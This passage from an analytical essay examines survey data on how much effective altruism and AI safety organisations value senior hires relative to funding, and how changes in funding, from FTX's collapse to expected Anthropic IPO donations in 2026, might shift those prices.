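The answers also suggest that these employers could have used more money in 2024. A donation is still useful to a leader who can spend another $5 million at no less than half her current effectiveness. However, leaders had a reason to exaggerate, since funders read the results. Most of these organisations also built the movement or raised money for it, so the $86 million is not an estimate of how much AI safety research could absorb.

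### Short of people or short of money?

Leaders also rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of money or of suitable people held back their organisations. 80,000 Hours published the ratings for two years side by side, based on 34 to 36 answers.

| | Funding, 2017 | Funding, 2018 | Talent, 2017 | Talent, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
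| 90th percentile | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The typical organisation was more talent-constrained than funding-constrained in both years, but funding constraints varied widely. Some leaders rated money as no constraint, and others gave it a 3 or a 4. An average price therefore combines answers from employers like the two institutes in the example. Many organisations reported no severe shortage of talent or funding, which 80,000 Hours took as a sign that they were already the right size or lacked something else, such as management capacity.

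In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism used a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how much funding and talent limited organisations. For funding, 1 meant that costs were never a practical limit and 5 meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. For talent, 5 meant that the organisation couldn't get any of the people it needed or was losing good ones. Converted to this scale, the 2018 means were 2.5 for funding and 3.8 for talent. Leaders' views had changed very little a year later.

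The Centre for Effective Altruism suggested that established organisations had found money and people about as fast as their growth required, and expected newer and smaller ones to differ. The talent scale was also easy to misread. A score of 1 included organisations that could hire many outstanding people if they had the capacity to absorb them, so a leader with plenty of applicants and no time to train them should have given a low score. That leader could easily have called this a shortage of talent and given a high score instead.

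### From Open Philanthropy to FTX

The surveys took place while the movement's finances were changing quickly. The 22 donors whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2016 expected to raise their combined giving from $5.6 million to $16.3 million a year within five years. Over the following year, Open Philanthropy began funding charities that serve the movement, sometimes covering up to half of their budgets. One large donor planned to give much more, and two others left to work for charities. 80,000 Hours raised its estimates to $11.1 million a year at the time and $38.7 million a year five years later.

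Even so, it did not think these charities had more money than they could use. It expected only about half of the donations to go to them, barely enough for the large ones that already existed. Many had been expanding their budgets by more than 50% a year, while donations were set to grow by 28% a year. At those rates, budgets would grow more than sevenfold over five years and donations only three and a half times. 80,000 Hours warned that money would run short unless new donors appeared.

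Open Philanthropy's policy of generally paying no more than half of an organisation's budget also affected the value of donations. When this limit constrained its grant, a dollar from another donor could bring in a second dollar from Open Philanthropy. The outside dollar was then worth up to twice as much to the organisation, so the value of a hire, measured in outside dollars, could be as little as half what it would otherwise have been.

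New donors did appear. In 2021, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that people had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, and that this total had grown roughly 37% a year since 2015. Much of the new wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some organisations lost grants they had been counting on. In Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the head of an animal welfare charity says that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

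The recovery was uneven. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists yearly giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on risks from AI, as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as in 2024.

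### Did the prices follow the money?

| Year | Funding conditions | Price for a senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy has begun to pay up to half of some budgets | Median removal value of $1 million |
| 2018 | Leaders rate funding as a slightly greater constraint | Median removal value of $3 million |
| 2021 | About $46 billion committed | No survey price |
| 2022–2023 | FTX collapses | No survey price |
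| 2024 | Eleven organisations could use another $86 million | Mean runner-up gap of $455,278 and vacancy value of $1.45 million |

Only the 2017 and 2018 surveys had questions similar enough to compare. The mean funding rating rose from 1.1 to 1.5, which suggests that the marginal dollar had become more useful, so under the model prices should have fallen. Mean prices fell a little, but median prices rose steeply. These results don't support the model, but they don't refute it either, because the groups of respondents also changed and talent ratings rose slightly.

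The 2024 figures may be lower because the movement had less money to spare after FTX collapsed, but the change in questions alone could also explain the drop. The only figures from the boom are Todd's own 2021 estimates. These already assumed that money had outgrown the supply of people, so they aren't independent evidence that the value placed on a hire rises with funding.

Comparing employers within one year avoids some of these difficulties. In 2017, giving more weight to organisations with larger budgets raised the mean price of a senior hire, with or without the outlier, and lowered the estimated benefit of doubling an organisation's funding. Larger employers thus seem to have gained proportionally less from extra money and put a higher price on senior hires, as the formula predicts. But the price may also be higher because a hire at a larger organisation achieves more.

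A better test would use answers that the surveyors already have, because many leaders in 2017 and 2018 both rated their funding constraint and put a monetary value on a hire. If easy fundraising explains the highest values, they should come mostly from people who rated funding at 0 or 1. 80,000 Hours published averages for each question but no such comparison. The surveys do not show hire values moving with funding, and the best reason to believe that they do is the arithmetic.

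### The money arriving in 2026

AI safety funding has grown much faster since the last price survey than it did between the earlier ones. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave $409 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, and the 2026 total is partly based on plans, but these flaws are unlikely to account for all of the roughly threefold increase.

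Some employers can now raise money very easily. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* praises its staff for encouraging grantees to propose bigger plans. One grantee, the AI safety lab Redwood Research, received more than $70 million over two years. Yet when the new funding programme grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, 581 projects applied and 33 received about $30,000 each. A director at a small project that was rejected should put a much lower dollar value on an equally good hire.

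More may come from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of donations:

| Source | Estimated value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving it away |
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
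| Pledge by seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | The pledges are revocable and not legally binding |

The first two together were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, and their value changes by roughly $1.6 billion for every dollar change in the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. Staff can put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that set money aside for charity, but no rule requires these funds to pay out a minimum each year.

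None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing to compete for it. But if 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, about three-quarters of what the field's main funders expected to give in 2026. The Astralis Foundation, one of the funders Manifund lists, would not receive any of it because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

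In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. He made this forecast conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Funders have already begun to act on such expectations, and those in global health have published their bars. A funder's bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness it will accept, so it shows roughly how much good the last dollar does. According to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 times a different benchmark to 1,000. For work that does the same amount of good, the price given by the formula rises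 by a third at GiveWell and doubles at Coefficient Giving.

GiveWell's change also helps check the lottery answers from 2017. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026. If ten times the money does 4.5 times the good, that increase should make the marginal dollar 26% less useful, and GiveWell lowered its bar by 25%. The close match is partly luck, since a funder's bar also depends on what it expects in later years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving is spending faster because it expects much more philanthropic money soon.

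### What a new survey would probably find

No published survey has asked AI safety employers to put a price on a hire since funding grew, so these estimates are predictions. If total funding for the field rises from $570 million to $1.85 billion and nothing else changes, the lottery answers imply that the marginal dollar would become about a third less useful, so the price of an equally useful hire would rise by about half. If established organisations' own budgets grew by the same factor, the 2017 answers about doubling their funding imply that prices would slightly more than double.

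The rise could be larger because experienced supervisors are scarce, which makes extra money harder to turn into good research. Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to give money away as fast as it would like. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Coefficient Giving had closed one open call for proposals so that staff could look for projects nobody had yet proposed. New organisations would make the rise smaller by giving funders more good uses for their money.

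Part of any rise would reflect a real increase in the good a hire does. A researcher with a larger budget for computing can run more experiments, and a grantmaker who improves every grant by 1% does more good when there are more grants to improve. In those cases V rises while m falls, and a price alone would not show how much each contributed. 80,000 Hours suggested asking what a donor should be willing to pay, or valuing hires in a unit other than dollars. It would also help to ask each leader how much good another $1 million would do.

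Funding could also fall sharply again. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft cited an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the main AI safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI. If funding for the field also fell by 80%, the two sets of 2017 answers imply that leaders should ask for 43% to 65% less money to give up the same people.
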